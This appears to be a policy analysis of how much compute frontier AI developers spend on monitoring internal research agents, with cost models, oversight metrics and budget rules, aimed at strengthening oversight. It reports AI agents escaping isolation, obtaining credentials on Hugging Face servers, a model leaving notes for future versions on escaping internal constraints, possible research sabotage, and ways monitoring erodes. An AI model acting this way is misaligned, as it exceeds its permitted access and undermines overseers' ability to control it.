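eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that OpenAI's agents mainly write code, run evaluations, troubleshoot research infrastructure and watch over training runs, and do little high-level planning. Most of this work sounds routine, but it can bring an agent into contact with the code that trains the next model and the tests that help decide whether that model is safe to release.

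The access also makes the agents useful. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a short text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. In about two hours, Claude worked through the running jobs, found the one setting responsible and confirmed a fix, which would normally have taken a person two or three days. If Anthropic had withheld the access, it would have lost most of those two or three days. A developer pays for monitoring so that it can grant such access with less risk.

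### Faults that are hard to see

An agent that breaks into another company's systems leaves network connections that an investigator can look up, but one that sabotages research may leave no comparable evidence. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that a model could distort results or steer researchers towards unpromising ideas, and that small actions like these are very hard to catch because nobody knows the right answer in advance.

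A monitor that reads the transcript can check whether the agent's conclusion follows from its results. Checking the results themselves may require running the experiment again. Suppose the experiments use five times as much compute as the agents that run them. Repeating a full session, including the agent's work, then takes six times the agent's original inference compute. Repeating one session in fifty would add overhead equal to 12% of the agents' inference compute, which is more than half of OpenAI's 20%.

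The evidence on accidental errors is better. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer built on Claude now reads every proposed change to the codebase. The company tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. The engineers who wrote the code had missed these bugs, so catching a third is a real gain, but the reviewer would still have missed the rest. These bugs also eventually caused visible failures, which a wrong conclusion in a research project may never do.

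The harm can also outlast the session. A fault in training code or data can affect the next model, which may itself do research or monitor other agents. Transformer cites a Reuters report that a model OpenAI used internally left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's internal constraints. Such notes could affect later models even if nothing else went wrong in the session.

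### How much work the agents do

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, which covers a post the company published on 17 September. The figure counts agents running at the same moment, so the number of sessions in a month is much higher, and it leaves out other platforms. If the number holds around the clock, the agents work about 5 million hours a week, as many as 126,000 people with 40-hour jobs. (An hour of an agent's work may of course be worth more or less than an hour of a person's.)

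An online monitor checks every action these agents take before it runs, usually within seconds. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in total. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* also reports the one-in-47,000 rate. If all the decisions came from the 30,000 agents, each agent made one about every 80 seconds on average.

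This is blocking monitoring on a very large scale. Anthropic's earlier documents listed blocking classifiers but did not say how much they covered. If each check takes five seconds and the agent waits for it, the agents lose about 6% of their time. The compute cost is unknown. In the worked session, monitoring cost 14 times as much as the agent when a model of the same price reread the whole transcript without a cache, so this monitor is unlikely to work that way. The low rate of blocking doesn't show how well the monitor works, because it could result from either well-behaved agents or a lenient monitor.

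The number of agents also makes monitoring harder. Anthropic wants its offline system to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents, which a monitor that reads one transcript at a time may miss. But 30,000 agents form about 450 million pairs, so no developer could compare every agent with every other. Developers have to rely on summaries or on searches for known patterns, and either can miss important details.

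Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The Decoder reports a share above 90%, apparently using a broader count. Neither figure measures Claude's share of compute or of the most important decisions. The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, so the part Claude writes is now at least 6.4 times the entire 2024 amount. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but the volume matters for oversight because a person or a monitor has to read all of it.

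More recently, Anthropic tried to measure how much of its research Claude directs by rating internal work records, including Slack messages, on a scale devised by Epoch AI. Claude "led" 26% of AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means Claude completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked with full autonomy.

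Transformer reports that OpenAI disclosed this summer that the share of its computing power used for writing internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months, doubling about every 27 days. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%, so much of the growth reflects a small base. That pace can't last long, because a share that has reached even 5% can grow only another twentyfold.

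More recent figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of compute a day on agents, and those at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. The average must therefore be at least $940 a day. At a 20% overhead, monitoring would cost more than $120 a day for the median researcher and more than $1,400 for one at the 90th percentile.

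OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person than ever before. eWeek notes that the company's available compute had grown too, so the agents may not explain the whole increase. Over the previous six months, people still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

When researchers step in to correct an agent, they have to look at what it is doing, so their corrections are a form of oversight that no compute budget includes. Anthropic's staff have been correcting and redirecting Claude less and less for a year, which the company believes is mostly because Claude's work has improved. Even if that is the whole explanation, people now see less of the work as it happens, and automated monitoring has to make up for it.

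### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight a company achieves. Oversight, in the paper's sense, means that people understand the research process and use that understanding to control it, for example by reviewing agents' output for errors. The paper also distinguishes the oversight a company achieves from its capacity for oversight, which includes its experts' knowledge and time and its monitoring tools. A company with excellent monitors can still have a large gap if it decides they cost too much to run.

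Automating AI research could narrow or widen the gap between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Agents produce logs, written reasoning and internal states that people don't, and a company can monitor agents continuously, which employees would not accept for themselves. Agents can also help build better monitors, and they may eventually make fewer errors than people. But they produce more work per hour to check, and faster progress raises the stakes of each decision. Researchers could use the time they save for oversight, but Chan and colleagues note that the researchers could instead use it to make models more capable, which would increase the need for oversight.

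The paper proposes 14 metrics for companies to track. The table shows six of them that could reveal monitoring falling behind.

| Metric | Warning sign | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate in tests with planted sabotage | Monitors catch a smaller share | Instructed sabotage may differ from the real thing |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | People adopt AI recommendations with less review | Relies on staff judgement |
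| How researchers spend their time | Review time stays flat while agents' output grows | Time spent is a poor guide to quality |
| Defects in agents' output | More defects, or later discovery | Misses defects that nobody finds |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Rising number or severity | Depends on the monitors it helps to judge |
| Actions agents may take without approval | The list gets longer | Practice may differ from policy |

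Chan and colleagues say that, of these measures, the defect rate tracks the gap directly. They suggest that companies randomly sample agents' work, record what kind of review each piece received, and count the defects that turn up later. If defects rise under the same level of review, the agents' work needs more oversight than before.

Some of the metrics, such as the number of incidents, mean little alone. Suppose a company finds 20 attempts at subversion one year and 32 the next. If its monitors caught 50% of planted sabotage in the first year and 80% in the second, the best estimate is 40 attempts in each year, and the monitoring has improved. If they caught 50% in both years, the estimate rises from 40 to 64. These estimates assume that real attempts are as easy to catch as planted ones. Readers given only the incident counts could not tell the two cases apart.

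The paper also recommends tracking how compute is divided among activities such as training, experiments, internal inference and external deployment, but it doesn't include monitoring as a category. Adding it would show whether compute for monitoring keeps up with internal inference. Companies probably have most of the data already, since they track compute closely to plan their infrastructure.

Anthropic's September figures mainly cover the need for oversight: how many agents run, how much they decide and how much of the research they lead. Its counts of blocked actions and flagged transcripts show that the monitors are active, but nobody can calculate the gap from them without a detection rate or a defect rate. Chan and colleagues also warn that many of their metrics lag behind events, so the company may have little time left to respond once one looks bad.

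### Monitoring's share of research compute

The conversion formula from the first section also applies to research compute alone. Let *x* be the compute used for experiments, including training runs, divided by the compute used for the agents' inference. If monitors examine only the agents, the monitored share of research compute is 1/(1 + *x*). With *x* = 5 and a monitoring overhead of 20% of the agents' inference compute, monitoring adds 0.2/6, or about 3%, to research compute.

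But the experiments include reinforcement learning samples, which also count as inference. Let *b* be the share of experiment compute that goes to samples with a monitor on them. Monitoring then adds

*o* × (1 + *b* × *x*) / (1 + *x*)

to research compute. If *b* is 0.4, then 2 of the 5 units for experiments are monitored samples. Together with the agents' 1 unit, that makes half of all research compute, and monitoring adds 10%. The estimates of 3% and 10% can therefore describe the same developer, depending on whether it monitors its training samples.

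| Compute for experiments, relative to agents | Monitors on agents only | Monitors on agents and training samples (*b* = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Five times | 3.3% | 10% |
| Twice | 6.7% | 12% |
| The same | 10% | 14% |

The five-to-one ratio and the value of *b* are assumptions. The right-hand column is probably the better guide for OpenAI's most capable models, because by October the company was monitoring all of their reinforcement learning. OpenAI's rules don't require monitoring of experiments on smaller models, which would lower the average. The overhead may also differ between training samples and long agent sessions.

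Sampling could bring the higher estimate most of the way down to the lower one. If the developer monitors all of its agents' work but only a tenth of the training samples, monitoring adds 4% instead of 10%. A tenth of the samples would be enough to find frequent faults, but probably not rare ones.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. A 3.3% share of that would be $167 million, and a 10% share would be $500 million. Today's amounts are probably much larger. Epoch estimates that by late 2025 OpenAI was spending on inference at more than five times the 2024 rate, and research compute has presumably grown as well.

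Anthropic reported that safety work used about 6% of its compute for AI research and development in a sample week in July, and about 12% of its compute for research driven by AI. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes this compute as going to "safety monitoring", but Mint and CNA describe it as safety work, which would also include research on making models safer, so the share spent on monitoring alone may be lower. CNA adds that Anthropic considers the figures conservative, because it counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally.

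If the 6% includes monitoring, Anthropic's monitoring used at most that share of compute in July. A developer whose monitoring adds 10% to its research compute uses about 9% of the new total for monitoring, which is more than Anthropic's whole safety share. So either Anthropic's monitoring used much less than 9% in July, or the company counts it somewhere else.

### The same percentage of a larger total

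If monitoring is a fixed percentage of the agents' inference compute, it grows as fast as that inference does and can grow faster than total research compute. Suppose a developer uses 500 units of compute for experiments and 100 for agents, and sets monitoring at 20% of the agents' compute. Monitoring then takes 20 units and adds 3.3% to research compute. If experiments double to 1,000 units while the agents' inference grows tenfold to 1,000, monitoring takes 200 units and adds 10%.

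OpenAI's hundredfold rise would have an even larger effect, though only on the monitoring of internal coding. If the overhead stayed the same and total compute didn't shrink, that monitoring would need at least a hundred times as much compute as six months earlier. Cheaper inference reduces the cost in dollars, but it also makes the agents cheaper to run, and the company may respond by running more of them.

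Human review does not automatically increase with the agents' work. At Anthropic, the offline system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, about ten times as many as in earlier accounts, perhaps partly because the monitor has become more sensitive. People read only about 50 of them, up from roughly 30. If each transcript took ten minutes to read, reading all 100,000 would require more than 400 full-time reviewers.

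The same calculation applies to individual researchers. A session cost $11.20 in the worked example, so a researcher who spends $600 a day can run about 54 sessions. Reading each transcript for ten minutes would take nine hours. A researcher who spends $7,000 a day would need more than a hundred hours to read that day's transcripts.

Faster agents also make review a larger share of each project's time. If a task takes a person nine hours and its review takes one, an agent that works ten times as fast cuts the total from 10 hours to 1.9, more than half of which is review. Even an agent that worked instantly could not bring the total below an hour. Anthropic predicted in June that human review would become the bottleneck once people could no longer read code as quickly as Claude wrote it, and The Decoder reports that for code this has already happened. In November, METR found that Anthropic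 was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

A company can hire more reviewers, but they need to understand the research. Chan and colleagues warn that people who stop doing the hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge of systems and code needed to spot errors. One Anthropic employee, quoted in the company's June account, had not written any code for about five months.

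## How large a monitoring budget can be justified

The usual economic rule is that a developer should keep spending on monitoring until the next dollar prevents less than a dollar of expected harm. Expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of losing $5 billion in a year counts as $500 million. To apply the rule, a developer would need to know how much harm its agents would do without monitoring and how much of that harm each level of spending would prevent, but nobody has measured either.

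### The rule applied to an invented developer

An invented developer spends $1 billion a year on the inference it monitors. Its monitoring overhead is *m*, so the monitors cost *m* billion dollars. Without them, it expects to lose *L* billion dollars a year to its agents' misbehaviour. The monitors detect a share 1 − e^(−20*m*) of the harm, and for now detection always prevents the loss. The expected loss that remains is *L* × e^(−20*m*), so the developer's total cost in billions is

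*m* + *L* × e^(−20*m*)

Raising *m* slightly increases the first term and reduces the second. At overhead *m*, one more dollar of monitoring prevents 20 × *L* × e^(−20*m*) dollars of harm. The total is lowest where that amount is exactly one dollar:

20 × *L* × e^(−20*m*) = 1, which gives *m* = ln(20 × *L*) / 20

If *L* is 0.05 (an expected loss of $50 million), the first dollar of monitoring prevents one dollar of harm and every later dollar prevents less, so the best overhead is zero. Larger losses give these results:

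| Expected loss without monitoring | Best overhead | Monitoring bill | Harm detected | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 0 | 0 | 0 | $50 million |
| $500 million | 11.5% | $115 million | 90% | $50 million |
| $5 billion | 23% | $230 million | 99% | $50 million |

With this detection curve, the developer always stops adding monitoring when $50 million of expected loss remains. A tenfold increase in the expected loss without monitoring raises the best overhead by only 11.5 percentage points. OpenAI's 20% would be the best choice only if the expected loss without monitoring were about $2.7 billion, nearly three times the cost of the inference.

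*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models how much firms should spend on defending the AI systems they deploy. It has a similar cut-off: a firm should spend nothing on AI-specific defence when its AI isn't very capable and a breach wouldn't cost much. Above the cut-off, returns fall more slowly than in the earlier example. The next table adapts the model's curve to the invented developer, with the first dollar preventing as much harm as before. It also shows the results if monitors are half or twice as effective for the same money.

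| Expected loss | Original curve | Half as effective | Twice as effective | Returns fall more slowly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 0 | 0 | 1.7% | 0 |
| $500 million | 11.5% | 16% | 7.5% | 11% |
| $5 billion | 23% | 39% | 13% | 45% |

With an expected loss of $5 billion, the best overhead ranges from 13% to 45%, depending on the curve. Worse monitors can justify a larger budget, because the developer needs more of them to catch the same harm, but if the monitors are bad enough, the best budget drops to zero.

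The assumption that detection always prevents the loss is also optimistic. If the monitors cannot detect half of the harm, or it happens before anyone can respond, only the other half can justify spending on monitoring. The best overhead for a $5 billion loss then falls from 23% to just under 20%, but the remaining expected loss rises from $50 million to $2.55 billion. The developer would need some other safeguard against most of that loss.

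In 2002, Gordon and Loeb showed that under fairly broad assumptions a company should spend no more than about 37% of its expected loss on information security. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this limit to AI agents and concludes that the controls on them should together cost no more than about a third of the harm expected from their actions. The invented developer stays within the limit, spending 23% of its expected loss in the $500 million case and under 5% in the $5 billion case.

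The limit doesn't hold for every detection curve. If a monitor cost $300 million to develop and caught nothing until it was finished, but then caught nearly everything, it would be worth developing to prevent an expected loss of $500 million, even at 60% of that loss.

### Arguments for spending heavily

One argument is that monitoring costs little compared with salaries and experiments. If OpenAI's median researcher costs $1 million a year, or $4,000 per working day, monitoring that person's agents at a 20% overhead costs about $120 a day and adds 3% to the cost of the researcher. For a researcher at the 90th percentile of agent use, it adds 35%, which is not small. The bill is also growing fast. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that output for the typical research employee had risen 124-fold since December. If spending rose at the same rate,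 monitoring that person's agents would have cost about a dollar a day in December.

Compute already costs some developers more than everything else combined. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). That is 58%, so monitoring that added 10% to the compute bill would raise total operating expenses by almost 6%. Even a small monitoring budget can be a waste of money if the monitoring prevents nothing.

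Incidents are also expensive because they can interrupt training. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer, and The Tribune reports that it later stopped training its most advanced models for 11 days, until 1 October. Anthropic's accounts give a sense of what those 25 days of pauses in a few months could cost. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the company spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, or about $33 million a day. At that rate, 25 days would cost about $820 million. If the chips did other useful work and only a fifth of the value was lost, the cost would be around $160 million. In the worked case, an expected loss of that size justifies an overhead of about 6% before counting any other harm.

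However, better monitoring would not necessarily have prevented both pauses. In September, OpenAI's monitors caught the model's escape quickly, but the company still paused training to strengthen its isolation. Monitoring may have kept that incident small, but it also revealed the problem that led to the pause. Finding such problems is useful in the long run, but a developer that counts avoided pauses as a benefit of monitoring should also count the pauses it causes.

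Much of the harm falls on people outside the company. In July, according to Diario TI, OpenAI's agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials for its platform. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a case from March in which an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours. If the invented developer expects its agents to cause $500 million of harm but would bear only a tenth of it, the best monitoring overhead for the developer alone is zero. When everyone's losses are counted, the best overhead is 11.5%, or $115 million, which would prevent $450 million of harm.

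*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) finds a related problem in how much AI capacity firms install. In its model, each owner accounts for the losses its own agents will cause it, but treats the risk that all firms share as unaffected by its own choices. The private return on more AI therefore differs from the return to society.

Companies eventually bear some of these outside losses through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. That narrows the gap but can't close it for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. For losses that large, the budget depends almost entirely on the shape of the detection curve. With an expected loss of $1 trillion, the best overhead is 50% under the original curve and about 700% under the curve with slower-falling returns. At 700%, a developer should probably ask whether to run the agents at all.

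The last argument for heavy spending is that monitoring produces evidence about how models misbehave, which can help make later models safer. OpenAI's alignment investigators collect examples for this purpose. The evidence also helps developers set the monitoring budget. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out, an organisation that can't reconstruct what its agents did can't estimate the harm they might do, so it can't tell whether it is spending too much on oversight.

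Evidence is worth more if it comes early. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers during 18 months of very rapid progress. The main scenario assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if the company keeps 5% of its compute in safety research. Raising that to a constant 14.8%, by taking compute from customers, reduces the chance to 58%. Starting with more than a third of compute in safety research and then cutting back reduces the chance to 51% for the same total loss to customers, because knowledge gained early protects every later stage.

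Gan's model is about safety research, so it applies only to the part of monitoring that gives the developer lasting knowledge. That part may not need a large budget, because a random sample is enough to find common faults, and the hundredth example of a fault is usually less informative than the first. Gaining this knowledge is a good reason to review a well-chosen sample closely, but a weaker reason to have a model read every transcript.

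### Arguments for restraint

Compute is scarce, and a developer that uses it for monitoring has less for research or customers. According to the Free Press Journal, OpenAI has cautioned that the availability of compute may increasingly determine how fast its experiments can run. Safety experiments need the same chips, so heavy monitoring could slow the research that would reduce the need for monitoring.

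The list price of compute can greatly understate this cost. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. In the first half of 2026, the company earned $16.29 billion in revenue and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, or almost $7 earned for every dollar spent. If each dollar of compute used for monitoring really cost the invented developer $7, the best overhead would fall from 11.5% to 1.8% for a $500 million expected loss, and from 23% to 13% for a $5 billion one.

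Seven dollars is probably too high, because it is an average and the next customer may be worth much less than the existing ones. Anthropic also links its recent revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. A developer pays the ordinary price for monitoring capacity if it includes monitoring in its chip orders, but has to take chips from other uses if it adds monitoring in an emergency.

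A developer can also take the compute from customers or capability research instead of safety research, and Gan compares these two options. Slowing capability research gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate, but it prolongs the company's exposure to risk at each stage and makes customers wait longer for better models. Under Gan's main assumptions, taking compute from capability research does less harm than taking it from customers once capability research uses more than 64% of a company's compute. In the first half of 2026, at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending went to something other than paying customers, although that includes free users and internal use. Gan's result also depends on how quickly extra service becomes less valuable to customers, and Gan describes the rate used as a choice, not an estimate.

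Diminishing returns are another reason for restraint. On the original curve, the first five percentage points of overhead detect 63% of the harm, while going from 20% to 25% detects only about one percentage point more. With an expected loss of $500 million, those last five points cost $50 million and prevent less than $6 million of harm. Gan's simulations of safety research show the same pattern. When customers give up 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have received during the 18 months, the chance of catastrophe falls by 24 points. Tripling that sacrifice lowers the chance by another 15 points, and doubling the tripled amount lowers it by only 6 more.

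Diminishing returns can be a reason to reallocate the monitoring budget instead of cutting it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites elaborate review of low-stakes actions as an example of misplaced spending. Returns don't diminish when a developer is worried about a single disastrous session and picks sessions for review at random.

Isolation and better alignment may reduce more risk per dollar than monitoring. OpenAI now cuts its entire frontier training cluster off from the internet and looks for weaknesses by having its strongest models try to escape. If isolation alone cut the hypothetical developer's expected loss from $500 million to $50 million, its best monitoring overhead would be zero. Developers can also let agents do less on their own. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) derives a condition for the cheapest level of automation, which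 is lower when failures are more likely or more severe, when automation makes them spread more easily, and when human oversight is cheap.

It is hard to know whether isolation removed 90% of the risk. Both the July and September incidents began in environments that OpenAI believed were isolated, and the company says it learned from July not to rely on isolation alone. Monitoring is one way a developer finds out that its isolation has failed. Isolation also reduces risk less for agents that need access to real systems to be useful. OpenAI says it relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and that alignment and system-level controls become more important as the model gains access.

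The fourth concern is false confidence. Managers may treat a large monitoring budget as proof of safety and give agents more access because of it. But the same spending can detect less harm when a new model is harder to monitor, as The Stack reports GPT-6 Astra is. If a new model made the invented developer's monitors half as effective, a 20% overhead would miss 13.5% of the harm instead of 1.8%. With a $5 billion expected loss, the remaining loss would rise from about $92 million to $677 million.

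Regular testing with planted misbehaviour would help with this overconfidence, because managers would see a detection rate as well as a bill. The tests also use compute, which the developer should count in the monitoring budget. A smaller budget wouldn't solve the problem, since a company can be just as overconfident about cheap monitoring.

### Three ways to set the budget

A company doesn't have the figures to recalculate the best monitoring overhead every week, so it needs a simpler rule. It could commit to a fixed percentage, require a certain detection rate, or set the level of monitoring according to a model's capability and access.

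#### A fixed percentage

A percentage is easy to announce and fairly easy to audit. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), published in *Science* in May 2024, is the best-known precedent. It proposes that large technology firms and public funding bodies spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on a list of technical problems and on making AI safe and its use ethical. The publisher's press release, reproduced in Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*, shortened this to a third of their budgets, which is a much larger sum for a technology company.

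Neither version is specifically about the compute used for monitoring. The problems on the list include overseeing capable systems, understanding how they work and testing them for dangerous abilities. Developing a better monitor would clearly count. A company could argue that running one every day also counts as ensuring safety, but the proposal doesn't specify how much should go to that. It bases the figure on the scale of the risks and a comparison with spending on capabilities, not on an estimate of how much harm each dollar would prevent.

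In 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the compute it had already secured to research on aligning superintelligent AI. That promise is unrelated to its 20% figure for monitoring overhead, which is an estimate, not a target.

Gan provides some support for constant shares. A regulator that commits to one before knowing how well safety research works does almost as well as one that knows in advance. Across ten versions of the model, the commitment raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points at the main budget. The increase can reach nearly 6 points if safety work also speeds up capability research, because the regulator could then have required more safety work within its budget. These comparisons are only between constant shares, and the plan that spends early lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 7 points relative to the best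 constant share, at the same cost to customers.

Another problem with a fixed percentage for monitoring is that it doesn't account for what the agents can do. If the invented developer doubles its monitored inference while its expected loss stays at $500 million, the best overhead falls from 11.5% to 8%. If the inference stays the same and the agents become ten times as dangerous, the best overhead rises to 23%. A fixed percentage also gives engineers little reason to make monitoring cheaper, since the company has to spend the money anyway.

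#### A required detection rate

Under this rule, the developer spends as much as it needs to catch a given share of harmful activity. On the original curve, catching 90% requires an overhead of 11.5%, 99% requires 23%, and 99.9% requires 34.5%. Engineers who find a cheaper way to reach the target save the company money. The budget also rises when models become harder to monitor. If monitors became half as effective, catching 99% would require an overhead of 46%, and the developer would have to decide openly whether to accept that overhead, accept a lower catch rate or restrict the model.

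The target needs a limit on false alarms, because a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall. It also depends on tests with planted misbehaviour, which may be easier to catch than real misbehaviour. A developer could meet the target by improving its monitors only on the kinds of misbehaviour in the tests.

OpenAI has moved some way towards this approach. Its guidelines of 29 September for reinforcement learning recommend live monitoring with high recall and a system that can automatically pause a run, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express. The article mentions no required rate, and the guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment. OpenAI also wants to build safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, but it calls them an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous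 as those in aviation or nuclear power.

#### Tiers by capability and access

The third approach is to monitor most closely where a model could do the most damage. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies this principle to safeguards in general. A model with High capability, meaning it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model with Critical capability, which could open new routes, also needs them during development. OpenAI already allocates its monitoring coverage in a similar way.

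Dividing work into tiers can save a lot of money. The next table splits the hypothetical developer's $1 billion of inference into three kinds of work that have very different expected losses but the same detection curve.

| Work | Inference | Expected loss | Best overhead | Monitoring bill | Loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models without tools | $600 million | $10 million | 0 | 0 | $10 million |
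| Agents in closed-off environments | $300 million | $90 million | 9% | $27 million | $15 million |
| Agents with access to research systems | $100 million | $400 million | 22% | $22 million | $5 million |
| Total | $1 billion | $500 million | 4.9% on average | $49 million | $30 million |

A uniform overhead of 11.5% would cost $115 million and leave an expected loss of $50 million. The tiers cost less than half as much and leave a smaller loss because they concentrate spending on the work that needs it.

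But this depends on putting each kind of work in the right tier. If half of the $400 million expected loss came from the work in the first row, which has no monitoring, the remaining loss would be about $228 million, far more than under the uniform overhead. OpenAI's unmonitored cyber evaluations in July were a mistake of this kind. Running a probe on all activity and reviewing a small random sample more closely would help limit the losses from such mistakes at little cost.

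Work can also move into a higher tier without anyone deciding to move it. Srikumar and Nguyen report that tools for taking action, such as editing files or making payments, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use between November 2024 and February 2026. A developer that assigned tiers by job title or product name could miss a change like that, so it needs to check what each agent can do.

Fist, Khan and colleagues propose something similar for AI research as a whole in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They would set thresholds at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks, and give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safer work after crossing one. They also want any policy to cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks turn out to be unlikely. Tiered monitoring fits that test fairly well, because the tiers that use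 the most compute apply only to models whose capabilities and access warrant them.

A developer can set a required detection rate for each tier, for example 90% in one and 99% in the next. Those requirements then determine the percentage it spends on monitoring. That percentage would still be worth publishing, because outsiders would have reason to question a fall in spending that came without new evidence that the monitors catch as much as before.

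## How commercial pressure could shrink monitoring, and what could protect it

A company that openly cuts its monitoring budget has to defend the cut to its safety staff and perhaps to the public. A budget can also shrink through small changes that people make for other reasons, and nobody has to add up their effects. For example, a manager might exempt a project from monitoring because it is running late, or an engineer might switch to a monitor that uses less compute because another team needs the chips.

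### Small changes that add up

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), the Oxford and SaferAI analysis, describes how a company's controls could weaken even if each one works as designed. It models the internal use of a coding agent as six connected activities, such as merging the agent's code, monitoring its sessions and setting policies for the other activities. It then examines what would happen if several activities were at the least strict end of the acceptable range at the same time.

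One way commercial pressure could weaken monitoring is through "correlated control drift". Exceptions to the permission rules accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything real, and review requirements stay the same while the volume of code grows. Each change makes sense by itself, but they all respond to the same pressures, such as the push for productivity and alert fatigue. The controls therefore loosen together, and a problem that gets past one is more likely to get past the next.

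Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and have not confirmed that this happens at any company. Their method also assumes that everyone involved is doing their best, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately works against its controls. Even so, a few modest changes can weaken monitoring substantially. In an invented example, a developer spends $1 billion a year on inference, monitors all of it at a 20% overhead, and catches 90% of the harmful activity, which is spread evenly over the work. It then makes four changes in a year.

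| Change | Monitoring bill | Overhead on monitored inference | Harmful activity caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | $200 million | 20% | 90% |
| Exempt a tenth of the work | $180 million | 20% | 81% |
| Switch to a monitor at half the price that catches 80% of what it reads | $90 million | 10% | 72% |
| Read only three-quarters of the remaining sessions | $68 million | 10% | 54% |
| Drop rules that never caught anything real, which lowers the 80% to 75% | $68 million | 10% | 51% |

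The monitoring bill falls by two-thirds, and the share of harmful activity that the developer misses rises from 10% to 49%. Only one of the four changes would show up in the overhead. Exemptions and sparser sampling don't affect the overhead, because it counts only inference that a monitor examines. Switching to a cheaper monitor halves it, but an outsider could easily mistake that for better engineering.

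Dropping rules that have never caught anything saves almost no compute. Staff might drop them to reduce false alarms or because they look like clutter, but a rule against a rare disaster will usually have caught nothing. If the disaster has a 1% chance of happening in any year, there is a 97% chance that three years will pass without one. If it would cost $5 billion and the alert would come in time to prevent it, the rule is still worth $50 million a year on average. The developer can test the rule much better by planting an example than by waiting for a real one.

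Growth in the agents' inference can have the same effect as cutting the monitoring budget. If that inference grows tenfold in a year and the monitoring budget only doubles, the budget falls from 20% of the agents' inference to 4%, even though the company can truthfully say it doubled spending on monitoring.

Evidence that a model is better aligned can also become a reason to monitor it less. In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI interprets this as better alignment, and it may be right. But the company also reported that Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor, so part of the drop could come from monitors missing more misaligned behaviour. A manager who wants to free up chips for other work would have an incentive to favour the first explanation.

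### Pressures that leave the budget alone

Commercial pressure can make monitoring less effective even if a developer spends the same amount on it. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a new design that needs less computing power for each prompt, at a time when many businesses complain about the price of the most advanced models. The design also has the model do part of its reasoning in a form other than natural language, which makes it harder for people to follow what it is doing and why. A developer that adopts such a design to compete on price may catch less misbehavior unless it increases its monitoring budget.

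According to the newsletter thezvi, commercial pressure could also change how companies use monitoring. A company that pays a 20% overhead for protection against worst cases will want more for its money, and the obvious extra use for the monitors' findings is to train models to behave better. OpenAI says it avoids this because such training can teach a model to hide its misbehaviour. Avoiding it means not training on information the company has already paid for.

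### Why a company might let it happen

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has claimed that the company's revenue is directly related to its computing power, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI shows clear compute and revenue scaling to soothe investor worries*. By her figures, OpenAI's computing power roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. A manager who believes that every added chip brings in revenue will see using chips for monitoring as losing revenue.

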